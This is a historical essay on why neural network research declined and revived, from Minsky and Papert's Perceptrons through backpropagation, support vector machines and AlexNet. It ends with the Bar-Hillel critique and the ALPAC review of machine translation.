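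Berkeley argues that the two camps were much less hostile than later histories suggest. He points out that Minsky built one of the first learning machines from artificial neurons in 1951 and wrote his doctoral dissertation on neural networks. He also relies on letters Minsky wrote to him in 1994. But documents from the 1960s support those histories. Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 that perceptrons had been controversial among scientists since 1957. A year later, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, saying the field's progress was "barely discernible". Minsky's early enthusiasm shows that he knew the subject well, but it doesn't rule out his later campaign against it.

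So dating the critique from the book's publication understates its influence. But most of what circulated before 1967 was argument and intuition. Minsky and Papert later recalled that it took them many months to prove their belief about connectedness, and Papert wrote that proving some of their intuitions took years. In 1961 Minsky was still qualifying his claim with "probably". The early critique may well have put funders off, but if so, they were responding to the judgement of two respected scientists who had not yet finished their proofs.

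The theorems also did not address how to train hidden layers, the obstacle that had stopped Widrow and Nilsson. Neural network researchers had identified this problem themselves. J. K. Hawkins described it in a 1961 review, and Rosenblatt listed it among fifteen open problems in 1962.

### Olazaran's account of closure

Olazaran uses the idea of closure to explain how a proof about one kind of perceptron became a reason to reject neural networks in general. Closure is the point at which scientists treat a dispute as settled and the losing side stops attracting people and money. Olazaran takes the idea from the sociologist Harry Collins, who argued that evidence alone never ends a dispute, because scientists can in principle always challenge an experiment or reinterpret a result. Something else must make further resistance impractical. The French sociologist Bruno Latour added that a side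 wins by recruiting allies, including sponsors and machines as well as other researchers, until its opponents lack the resources to keep arguing.

Both sides of the perceptron dispute could interpret the same limitations in their own favour. Minsky and Papert considered failure on parity a serious defect, and Block replied that people are bad at parity too. The evidence was even less decisive for networks with more layers, where Minsky and Papert relied on intuition and Block on hope. According to Olazaran, Minsky and Papert's interpretation won because they had stronger allies.

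The apparent success of a rival approach added to the proof's effect. By the mid-1960s, symbolic programs could prove theorems and play games. One of them, STUDENT, solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English, and Minsky claimed that it understood the language. That claim now looks badly exaggerated, but Berkeley notes that neural network researchers had nothing as impressive to show at the time. Funders who doubted perceptrons could therefore support symbolic programs instead of giving up on AI.

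ARPA also backed symbolic AI. It supplied about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to figures Olazaran takes from the sociologist James Fleck. Most of the money went to a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, where the leaders of symbolic AI worked. It also paid for computers, which were too expensive for most other groups. SRI's neural network project did not get a computer for simulations until 1964, near the end of the project. Because so much funding came from one agency, a few officials could decide which approach most American AI researchers would pursue. They had chosen symbolic AI years before *Perceptrons* came out, though the 75% figure does not show why.

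Digital computers helped symbolic AI, which consisted of programs and so gained directly as the machines became faster and cheaper. Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group had built special hardware with weights that varied continuously, as in the analogue computers of the time. By about 1965 most customers preferred digital machines. Neural network researchers could simulate their networks on these, but a machine that performs one operation at a time seemed poorly suited to studying a system whose units all work at once.

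These advantages were already in place when *Perceptrons* appeared. Olazaran calls the book the "last push" towards closure. Widrow and the SRI researchers had no reason to return to defend neural networks, so Block and Rosenblatt had to reply, with little money and few allies left.

Once a field treats a dispute as settled, the dispute tends to become harder to reopen, because students learn the winning methods and committees judge new work by the winners' standards. In 1973 the organisers of the main international AI conference decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the task for which Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of specific competing theories as evidence for their own. But such theories were absent partly because neural network research had already lost people and money, so their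 absence was weak evidence that neural networks could not have produced one.

Olazaran explains well how a negative verdict could extend beyond what was proved, but less convincingly why people left the field. He argues that technical superiority cannot explain why one side won, because the dispute itself decides what counts as superior. This is reasonable for multilayer networks, whose promise nobody could assess in 1969. But Widrow and Nilsson supported neural networks and wanted their training methods to succeed. The methods failed even by their standards, and no opponent had to persuade them of that. Olazaran reports these failures in detail, yet his theory explains the outcome mainly by rhetoric and allies.

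### Who carried on in the 1970s

Research on neural networks continued throughout the 1970s, mostly outside AI, and remained fairly strong in Europe. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw studied how the connections between two sheets of neurons could arrange themselves into an orderly map, as those between the eye and the brain do. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen developed networks that recall a whole stored pattern from part of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Igor Aleksander worked on networks in Britain, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari did so in Japan. Researchers who continued in the United States included Grossberg, James Anderson, Leon Cooper, Jack Cowan and Michael Arbib.

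Most researchers who continued to work on neural networks after the proof presented their work as neuroscience or psychology. Anderson studied human memory, for instance, and Grossberg developed networks that sort patterns into categories without labeled examples. A count of papers at AI conferences would therefore exaggerate the decline. But these researchers were scattered, and many did not know each other's work well. David Rumelhart, a psychologist who later helped revive the field, remembered them as isolated and almost invisible to AI researchers, psychologists and engineers.

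Minsky and Papert's theorems were the same everywhere, so if the proofs had been enough to end research, it should have declined about as much in Europe as in the United States. It declined less in Europe, which suggests that American conditions mattered, and ARPA's concentrated funding is the obvious candidate. The comparison is rough because many European researchers were trying to understand the brain, and a proof about pattern-recognising machines gave them less reason to stop. Brain modelling survived in the United States too, and networks fared worst where they competed directly with symbolic AI.

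### What Minsky and Papert said later

Minsky and Papert changed how they talked about *Perceptrons* as research on neural networks recovered. In 1981, when few people in AI worked on networks, Minsky spoke of having stopped the flow of papers. By 1988 the field was growing fast. At a large neural network conference that year, he opened his talk with "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil", and a 1989 book on computers reported that he regretted the chilling effect of *Perceptrons*. Some people took this as an apology. But according to Olazaran, Minsky spent the rest of the talk criticising the new methods for training networks.

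Papert held readers mainly responsible. He argued that AI researchers of the time expected one mechanism to explain all of intelligence, an attitude he called universalism. They wanted to know whether neural networks were good or bad in general, so they almost inevitably took a study of what one machine could and could not do as proof that all such machines were bad. He added that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

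This account of how readers lost sight of the book's scope is plausible, but it is also convenient for its author. Olazaran points out that by 1988 both Minsky and Papert had an interest in distancing themselves from the rejection of neural networks. The book's dismissive introduction and its remark about multilayer networks had also suggested the general verdict that readers drew from it. Papert's admission that they were partly fighting over money also makes it harder to believe that others misused a neutral piece of mathematics.

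Minsky and Papert reissued the book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. According to the blog post *reading perceptron book*, they felt that people had failed to learn its lesson and that history was repeating itself. In his *Foreword* to a later reissue, Bottou (2017) came to think that whether the book killed perceptron research is "the wrong question". He found it more interesting to ask what Minsky and Papert had understood that neural network researchers were still missing. His question is a sensible way to read the mathematics, but funders who want to know what a limitation result can do to a field still need to know whether the book killed perceptron research.

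### Weighing the explanations

The lack of a training method best explains why the Stanford and SRI groups left the field. Widrow and several SRI researchers independently described this problem, and their publications from the early 1960s confirm that they were working on it then. Better opportunities elsewhere also made leaving easier. *Perceptrons* came out about three years too late to explain their departure.

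General cuts in science spending explain less. They made all speculative research harder to fund, but ARPA went on supporting symbolic AI, so a shortage of money cannot by itself explain why neural networks lost so much more. The cuts probably contributed to Rosenblatt's difficulties in his last years. A more telling comparison is with analogue computers, which lost their market at about the same time as researchers left neural networks, even though nobody had published a proof against analogue computing. The early neural network machines may therefore have declined partly for reasons that affected a whole generation of hardware.

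The critique that circulated before the book probably had some effect, especially at ARPA. The clearest sign is Rosen's trouble selling the robot project. But it is hard to tell how much of the dislike he met came from Minsky and how much came from modest results and ten years of press coverage that had promised walking, talking machines.

*Perceptrons* probably mattered most after 1969, when it gave funders and students a respectable reason not to return to neural networks. The reason seemed mathematical even where it rested on Minsky and Papert's intuition. Minsky, Papert and Grossberg all believed the book had discouraged people, though they disagreed about whether it should have. In their statements, they don't identify any grant that an agency refused, or any student who changed topic, because of the book. Referees' reports on Rosenblatt's applications might document such a case, but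 Olazaran found information about Rosenblatt's funding hard to obtain and relied largely on two former ONR officials.

If Minsky and Papert had never published their proof, the Stanford and SRI groups would almost certainly still have left the field, and Rosenblatt would still have been short of money when he died. The most likely difference is that more young researchers would have spent the 1970s trying to train hidden layers. Even a few more could have mattered, because the field was small and had stalled on that problem.

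## Why did neural networks return, decline and return again?

In the 1960s researchers could not reliably train a hidden layer. They knew what a network's output should have been but not what each hidden unit should have done, so they could not tell which units had caused an error. In 1962 Rosenblatt proposed starting from the errors at the output and passing corrections back towards the input. Olazaran quotes him calling this a "back-propagating error correction procedure" and admitting that no quantitative theory of such systems existed yet.

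More than twenty years later, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, described a version that worked. The paper appeared as a technical report in September 1985 and as a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986. That year the three also presented the method in *Nature*, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They stressed that it could create useful new features, which the perceptron's training procedure could not.

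### How backpropagation works

The units in early networks switched from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A small change to a weight usually doesn't change such a unit's output, and occasionally flips it completely. Neither result shows whether nudging the weight would make the final answer slightly better. Mathematically, the slope of the unit's response is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite.

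Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. If "net" is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs plus an adjustable constant, the unit's output is

o = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

The output o rises gradually from near 0 to near 1, and the slope of the curve at any point is o(1 − o). A straight line also has a usable slope, but several layers of straight-line units can compute only what a single layer can.

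Training starts with small random weights. If all the weights were equal, the hidden units would all receive the same corrections and never learn to do different jobs. The program then repeats these steps for each training example:

1. It presents the input and computes the outputs of each layer in turn.
2. For each output unit, it compares the output o with the target t and computes an error signal, δ = (t − o) × o(1 − o).
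3. For each hidden unit, it takes the error signals of the units that this one feeds, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, and adds them up. It multiplies the total by the hidden unit's own slope, o(1 − o), to get the hidden unit's error signal. If there are more hidden layers, it works back through them in the same way.
4. It changes every weight by η × δ × s, where δ is the error signal of the unit at the receiving end, s is the signal that came along the connection, and η is a small number called the learning rate.

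Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the target is 0.9. Its error signal is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.072. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds it through a weight of 3, so the hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.072, or 0.054. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight of 3 rises by 0.018, and the weight from an input of 1 to the hidden unit rises by 0.027. Both changes push the output closer to 0.9.

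This procedure is a form of gradient descent. Each setting of the weights is like a point on a landscape whose height is the network's total error, and each step moves a little way downhill. Working out the slopes for all the weights takes about as much computation as running the network once, whereas testing each weight separately would require running it once for every weight.

Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the first large applications of backpropagation, told Olazaran that replacing the threshold with a smooth curve looked like a very small change but was mathematically "like night to day". Widrow wrote that the technique had never occurred to researchers in the 1960s because they worked almost exclusively with hard thresholds. The field's isolation probably also caused some of the delay. Paul Werbos developed an equivalent method in the 1970s and suggested using it to train multilayer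 networks, but the field did not take it up for about a decade. By 1985 David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently developed similar methods.

### What backpropagation left standing

Rumelhart and colleagues tested their method on the problems that *Perceptrons* had made famous. In one run, a network with a single hidden unit learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four possible input patterns. They trained networks on this problem hundreds of times and reported only two failures. They also trained networks to compute parity on inputs of up to eight digits. A network with four input units and four hidden units needed 2,825 passes through the 16 possible patterns.

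None of this contradicted the 1969 theorems. Minsky and Papert had proved that parity requires at least one feature that depends on every input, and every hidden unit in the parity network receives every input. They had also given the name "Gamba perceptrons" to perceptrons whose features are themselves simple perceptrons. A network with one hidden layer is a smoothed Gamba perceptron with trainable features.

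The network trained on parity learned essentially the same solution as Minsky and Papert's 1967 formula. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not known of this solution before the network found it.

Backpropagation was evidence against Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" about multilayer networks, and Rumelhart and colleagues claimed to have answered it. The method could train a much larger class of models than Rosenblatt's, but no counterpart to his convergence theorem guaranteed that it would find a solution. Backpropagation can settle in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby settings of the weights but not the lowest possible. Both times it failed on exclusive-or, the network gave the right answer for two inputs and 0.5 for the other two, and more training didn't help.

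### Why the revival began before backpropagation was famous

The American Institute of Physics organised a meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara in 1985, and 60 people attended. For the next one, at Snowbird, Utah, in April 1986, the organisers planned for two and a half times as many and still had to turn people away. The Nature paper on backpropagation didn't come out until that October. Some people at Snowbird may have read the technical report, but backpropagation can hardly explain all of the early growth.

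Physicists came to neural networks by another route. In 1982 John Hopfield showed that a network whose connections are equally strong in both directions settles into a stable state, much as a physical system settles into low energy. Such a network can store memories as stable states and recover a whole memory from part of it. Physicists could study these networks with mathematics they had developed for disordered magnets. Hinton and Sejnowski used a related idea in the Boltzmann machine, which could train hidden units before backpropagation. However, it worked only for symmetric networks, and its training procedure was slower and required the network to reach equilibrium twice.

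Psychologists had their own reasons to study neural networks, because a network could be valuable to them as a theory of the mind even if it was poor engineering. The Parallel Distributed Processing group, centred on the University of California, San Diego, used networks to model how people recognise words and learn the forms of verbs. Rumelhart and James McClelland edited the group's 1986 book. A reviewer that year quoted the psychologist George Miller as calling this work the most important revolution in psychology in his day.

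Faster computers helped all researchers, including those working on neural networks. The publisher's description of the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, mentions both the interest of physicists and computers that could simulate networks. Minsky told Olazaran that "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, but that a million was acceptable by the time of their interview. Parallel machines suited the theory well, but researchers did much of the work on ordinary computers. For example, Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained their program NETtalk in about 12 hours on a DEC VAX, a standard computer of the time.

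NETtalk was a neural network that learned to pronounce English text. It took seven letters at a time as input and produced a sound for the middle one. After training on 1,024 words, it was 95% accurate on those words and 78% accurate on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program that used hand-written rules, performed better. Supporters of neural networks replied that DECtalk had taken about 15 years of research, while NETtalk had taken a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, objected that the part comparable to NETtalk had taken only three years.

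Symbolic AI also ran into difficulties, but its commercial collapse came too late to start the neural network revival. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, researchers had found by the 1970s that even simple tasks seemed to need vast background knowledge. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and found them expensive to maintain. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. But attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, when people were already crowding into meetings on neural networks. Disappointment with symbolic AI more plausibly influenced DARPA, which began its study of neural networks in October 1987 and abandoned its flagship project for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of that year.

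### Researchers and money, 1985 to 1989

Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, two management researchers at MIT, used 2,740 abstracts to estimate the size of the field during the revival. Olazaran reports that they found it grew from about 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Attendance at meetings grew even faster, from 60 people in 1985 and 160 in April 1986 to 1,500 at a San Diego conference in June 1987 and 2,200 at its successor in 1988. The International Neural Network Society had 3,500 members by 1989.

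Some of the growth must have come from people who gave existing work a fashionable new name. Rappa and Debackere also surveyed 700 neural network researchers in 1990, and three-quarters had entered the field since 1984. Only 17.8% came from computer science, compared with 34.2% from electrical engineering and 19.2% from the physical sciences. The low share from computer science fits what its students were taught. The main AI textbooks ignored neural networks, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Much of the revival thus came from people who had not been taught the verdict against neural networks.

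DARPA's study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million. Jasper Lupo, the manager who had sponsored the study, told the 1988 conference that the technology was more important than the atom bomb. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months. Comparing the totals exaggerates the cut, because the approved programme was much shorter. Annual funding was about $14 million, instead of the proposed $49 million.

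DARPA's deputy director of research called the programme a gamble. He said it depended on a belief that large networks would do well on large problems, even though small networks did only modestly on small ones and the theory was not good enough to support that belief. The programme was funded partly to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods. By 1989 most of the big American funding agencies had neural network programmes, as did the European Community and several European governments, so no single agency could close the field by withdrawing.

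### Minsky and Papert's objections in 1988

As their opponents multiplied, Minsky and Papert added a new critique to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. In the passages Olazaran quotes, they argued that backpropagation was only a particular way to compute a gradient and did not escape the limits of "hill-climbing", the strategy of improving a system by small steps. They wrote that everybody in the early days of cybernetics had known that hill-climbing worked on easy problems but usually became impractical on larger ones, and that almost nothing had been proved about where backpropagation worked both efficiently and dependably. They also maintained that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connectedness.

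Minsky and Papert were also unimpressed by the experiments. They wrote that nobody could say whether 45,200 trials was a good or bad result for the parity network without knowing why it needed that many. Papert made the same point about a network that had taken 2,232 presentations to learn exclusive-or, and asked whether the machine was "smart or stupid".

Rumelhart and colleagues had anticipated much of this. In their 1986 chapter, they acknowledged that the method had all the problems of hill-climbing and that they had no definitive answers about local minima or training time. But local minima had been rare across hundreds of simulations, and they concluded that in practice the method led to a solution "in virtually every case". Minsky and Papert called such statements technically wrong and a distraction from studying the real difficulties.

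Both sides extrapolated from small problems to large ones. Minsky and Papert were right that the simulations could not justify such a general claim, because the networks had only a handful of units. But slow learning on parity was also weak evidence about practical tasks. In parity, changing any one digit reverses the right answer, so the most similar inputs need different outputs. In speech and handwriting, similar inputs usually need similar outputs, which makes these tasks much easier to learn from examples.

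Other critics argued that networks could add nothing to psychology. Donald Broadbent wrote in 1985 that a system that stores each item in its own place could perform any computation that a network performs with distributed memories, so the difference mattered only to people who study how the brain is built. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that two systems can compute the same thing and still differ in speed and in how they respond to heavy loads or difficult problems, which is what psychologists measure.

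None of these objections noticeably slowed the field. The same two critics had made a similar case against networks in 1969, when they faced a few poorly funded researchers who had no way to train hidden layers. By 1988 they faced a large community with a training method, several sponsors and programs to demonstrate, which may help explain why their objections had so little effect. But the 1969 critique also contained theorems about the machines that people associated with the name "perceptron", while the 1988 critique had no comparable theorem about backpropagation. The comparison therefore can't show how much a field's resources protect it from a strong negative result.

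### A decline without a decisive paper

The enthusiasm faded, though accounts differ on when. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that by the 1990s neither neural networks nor symbolic AI was academically fashionable. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s, when computer science students met neural networks as something new, and says the approach remained marginal until the 2010s. Both may be right, since a method can enter undergraduate courses while leading researchers are moving on to others.

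Neural networks had practical successes in these years. Researchers at Bell Labs, including LeCun, used US Postal Service data to train networks to read handwritten digits. In 1996 the technology went into commercial machines for reading cheques. But backpropagation needed a great deal of data and computing power, and few other problems had a ready supply of labelled examples. Error signals also tended to fade as they passed back through many layers.

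Other approaches were also attracting researchers. In the late 1980s Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural network camps adopted probabilistic methods within a few years.

It is harder to tell how much theoretical worries about training contributed. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote in a 2015 review in Nature that mainstream machine learning had largely abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s. They recalled a common belief that gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima, and said this rarely happens in large networks. Later events had vindicated all three by the time they wrote the review. Their recollections are good evidence that the worry existed, but not that it caused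 the decline.

Blum and Rivest gave a more rigorous reason for pessimism. Backpropagation was very slow in practice, and they asked whether the difficulty was inherent in training neural networks. They proved that training even a simple three-unit network is NP-complete. Their proof built on work by Stephen Judd, who had shown in 1987 that training is NP-complete for a broader class of networks. Judd's result holds even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the training examples right. But his hard networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs, so his result left open whether simple networks were also hard to train.

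### The appeal of support vector machines

Support vector machines, which Vladimir Vapnik and others developed at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, avoided local minima, and the hardness proofs did not apply to them. Like a perceptron, a support vector machine compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. If the two classes of training examples can be separated this way, many choices of weights usually do it. Training finds the weights that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

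For examples x with labels y of +1 or −1, training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise ½‖w‖² while keeping y(w·x + b) at 1 or more for every example. If no boundary separates the classes perfectly, a modified version allows violations but penalises them. Both versions are convex problems, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and standard methods reliably find it.

The machine draws curved boundaries by adding fixed features, such as products of pairs of inputs. For exclusive-or, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of ½ solves the problem without a hidden layer. A function called a kernel lets the program train as if it had all these products, without calculating each one. Blum and Rivest had used the same workaround, giving a perceptron the products of all pairs of inputs.

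Support vector machines also came with generalisation bounds, theorems that limit the error on new examples. With high probability, that error is at most the training error plus a term that shrinks as the margin widens and the amount of data grows. The bound need not depend on the number of features. The usual bounds for neural networks grew with the number of weights, so they were too loose to be useful for large networks. But the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a network will fail, and the bounds for support vector machines were also usually too loose to predict real error rates.

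Support vector machines also worked well. Handwriting recognition was neural networks' strongest field, but by 1998 the best models of both kinds misread fewer than 1% of the digits in a standard test. Because support vector machines were easier to train and better understood, researchers had good reason to switch even if they didn't believe neural networks had failed.

The limits that Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 seem to have deterred few people from using support vector machines. For inputs of 0s and 1s, a support vector machine whose kernel uses products of at most k inputs is a perceptron of order k. Their theorems therefore apply to it, and it cannot compute the parity of more than k inputs. Other kernels do not have this limit, but researchers used the limited ones too, because parity was not a task they needed to solve.

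### Why the hardness proofs did not predict practice

Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns the worst case, so it is evidence only against a fast training method that never fails. Engineers need a method that usually works on their data, and photographs or speech recordings need not resemble the training data that Blum and Rivest built from set-splitting problems.

Blum and Rivest's proof also fixes the size of the network. A trainer who gets stuck can add hidden units, and experiments in Rumelhart's laboratory had already shown that this helps. Yves Chauvin found that a network with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations to learn exclusive-or, while one with 32 needed about 120. Choosing a larger fixed network does not avoid the problem, because Blum and Rivest proved that training some larger networks is also hard in the worst case. But if the network is large relative to the number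 of training examples, fitting them can become easy. With inputs of 0s and 1s, for example, a separate hidden unit can recognise each positive example.

A network can fit its training examples just by memorising them, so easy fitting doesn't explain why large networks also do well on new data. The hardness proofs concern only whether a program can find weights that fit the training examples. The generalisation bounds do concern performance on new data, but neither kind of result reliably predicted how a large network would perform on a practical task.

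Blum and Rivest proved their theorem for threshold units. They expected it to extend to smooth units but left that question open. Theorists later proved hardness for several kinds of continuous unit. In 2021 Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that finding weights that bring the total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most specialists expect this to be harder than any NP-complete problem. By then people were training networks with billions of weights. The stronger theorems were compatible with this progress because they were about the worst case.

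### The Canadian group

According to Communications of the ACM, Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now CIFAR, supported him there. In 2004 it set up a programme on neural computation under his direction, with LeCun and Bengio among its members. The programme paid for regular meetings and some research when neural networks were out of favour with much of the machine learning community.

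Participants in the CIFAR programme have often credited it with keeping neural network research going. The support is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish because nobody can observe what its members would have done without it. LeCun and Bengio both had university posts and their own students. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was outside the programme, also kept developing neural networks and won a traffic-sign recognition competition in 2011. Research would therefore probably have continued without CIFAR, though with less contact between laboratories and perhaps more slowly.

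The CIFAR group met regularly and shared techniques and students, unlike the scattered researchers who had kept working on neural networks in the 1970s. It also had its own conference, the meeting on neural information processing, which began in 1987 and continued through the years when neural networks had little support. Keeping such a community together cost far less than the programme DARPA had considered in 1988.

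### ImageNet 2012

Speech recognition gave the first clear sign that neural networks were about to return. Hinton and two graduate students spent the summer of 2009 applying them to transcription at Microsoft. According to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Communications of the ACM, it took them only months to match a system the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon used it in Android phones.

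A 2012 result in ImageNet, an annual competition in recognising the contents of photographs, persuaded a much wider audience. Programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled images from 1,000 categories, then gave up to five labels for each new photograph. An answer counted as an error if none of those labels was correct. AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which used established computer vision methods.

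The winning result combined seven networks, two of which were also trained on additional ImageNet photographs. Without those two, the error rate was 16.4%, so the extra data explain little of the gap. Each network had about 60 million weights, far more than there were training images. The team trained them on graphics processors, which are video game chips that perform many simple calculations at once and cost little compared with a supercomputer.

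AlexNet still learned by backpropagation, but it did not use the S-shaped curve. Most of its units output zero when the weighted sum of their inputs was negative, and the sum itself when it was positive. This function has a sharp corner at zero, so the perfectly smooth units of 1986 had not been essential. Training needed a slope that was useful over a wide range of inputs.

AlexNet changed minds because independent organisers had tested every entry on the same photographs, and the losing programs included specialised ones that their designers had refined for years. It refuted none of the theorems about training, but researchers who still doubted that gradient descent could work on large problems now had to explain its lead of almost 11 percentage points. By 2024 other authors had cited the AlexNet paper more than 150,000 times.

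## What happens when an official review delivers the verdict?

Funders learned of the proofs about perceptrons and about training indirectly, through critics, textbooks and talk among colleagues. In two other well-known cases, funders commissioned reviews themselves. American agencies requested one on machine translation, which appeared in 1966, and Britain's Science Research Council requested one on AI, which appeared in 1973. Both dealt mainly with programs built from hand-written rules, the approach that had beaten neural networks in the competition for funding.

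### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Doubts about machine translation, like doubts about perceptrons, circulated for years before the document usually blamed. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, surveyed the field for the US Office of Naval Research, which also funded Rosenblatt's perceptron. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) supported this claim with a single example.

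In a story, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The story then says, "The box was in the pen," and a translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. A dictionary and a grammar do not contain this information.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start machine translation research, had suggested that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for readers because they bring knowledge of the world to the text. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that relies only on "pen" occurring near "inkstand" will choose the writing tool in both sentences, which is wrong in the second.

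Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called utterly chimerical. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

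The paper's example shows that a dictionary, a grammar and a list of nearby words are not enough to choose the right meaning. Despite its title, the paper does not prove the stronger claim that no "imaginable" program could do so. That claim rests on Bar-Hillel's judgement that nobody could supply the necessary knowledge. He did not consider a program that learns it from large amounts of text, which is how current systems handle such sentences.

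His criticism was also limited to full automation. He accepted that sentences of this kind might be rare in scientific articles, and he wanted translation centres where a machine did part of the work and a person corrected it. He thought researchers had misled their sponsors into waiting for full automation when a useful partial system was already within reach.

Bar-Hillel (1962) described the doubters as a small but apparently growing minority. One was Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had worked on machine translation. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique, and a year later he was on the committee that reviewed the field.

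### What ALPAC measured

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Defense and the CIA had paid for research on machine translation. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later wrote a sceptical letter about speech recognition, chaired the committee. In its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee reasoned that agencies could support such work either as science or for its practical benefits. Since the agencies had mostly wanted practical benefits, the committee asked whether the government needed machine translation and whether the machines did the job well.

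The committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent texts to specialists working at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also noted that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

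The Air Force ran a translation machine in Ohio and employed people to correct its output. An average document took 109 days and an urgent one 44, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The corrected translations cost the Air Force about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, not counting overheads or the equipment. Outside contractors charged it about $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service the equivalent of $21.60.

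Uncorrected machine translation was much cheaper but hard to read. In one test on physics texts, its readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee printed samples from four systems, two of which translated a word in a list of seeds as "onion/bow" because the Russian word means both. Any reader could have picked the right meaning from context, as with "pen".

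To decide whether uncorrected output could still save money, the committee used a formula for the saving S per 1,000 words:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation ($21.60 and $7.63), W is a reader's hourly pay ($10), N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions (0.16 and 0.08). With these values, the machine translation costs $13.97 less to produce, but each reader spends an extra 80 cents' worth of time on it, so human translation is cheaper overall once there are 18 or more readers.

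The answer depends heavily on the reading times. The committee took them from its own experiment, in which uncorrected output took twice as long to read. If it had used the 21% from the physics test, the break-even point would have been between 65 and 85 readers, depending on what "21% slower" means. That is still well below the 175 copies that one agency routinely distributed. But the committee counted every copy as a reader, although elsewhere in the report it worried about translations that nobody read.

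ALPAC concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It was more hopeful about computer aids for human translators. In a West German trial, translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text took 66% more time on average than those who had one.

The committee wanted agencies to fund computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by its use to translators, and to pay for practical work on making translation faster and cheaper. Before publication, Pierce added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's science policy committee, explained in a covering letter that people feared the report might also end support for that research if officials read it in isolation.

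### Did ALPAC end machine translation?

John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, wrote in *ALPAC* (1996) that the ALPAC report, an official review of the field, ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and persuaded the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. He wrote that an interest in the subject was "almost shameful" for years afterwards.

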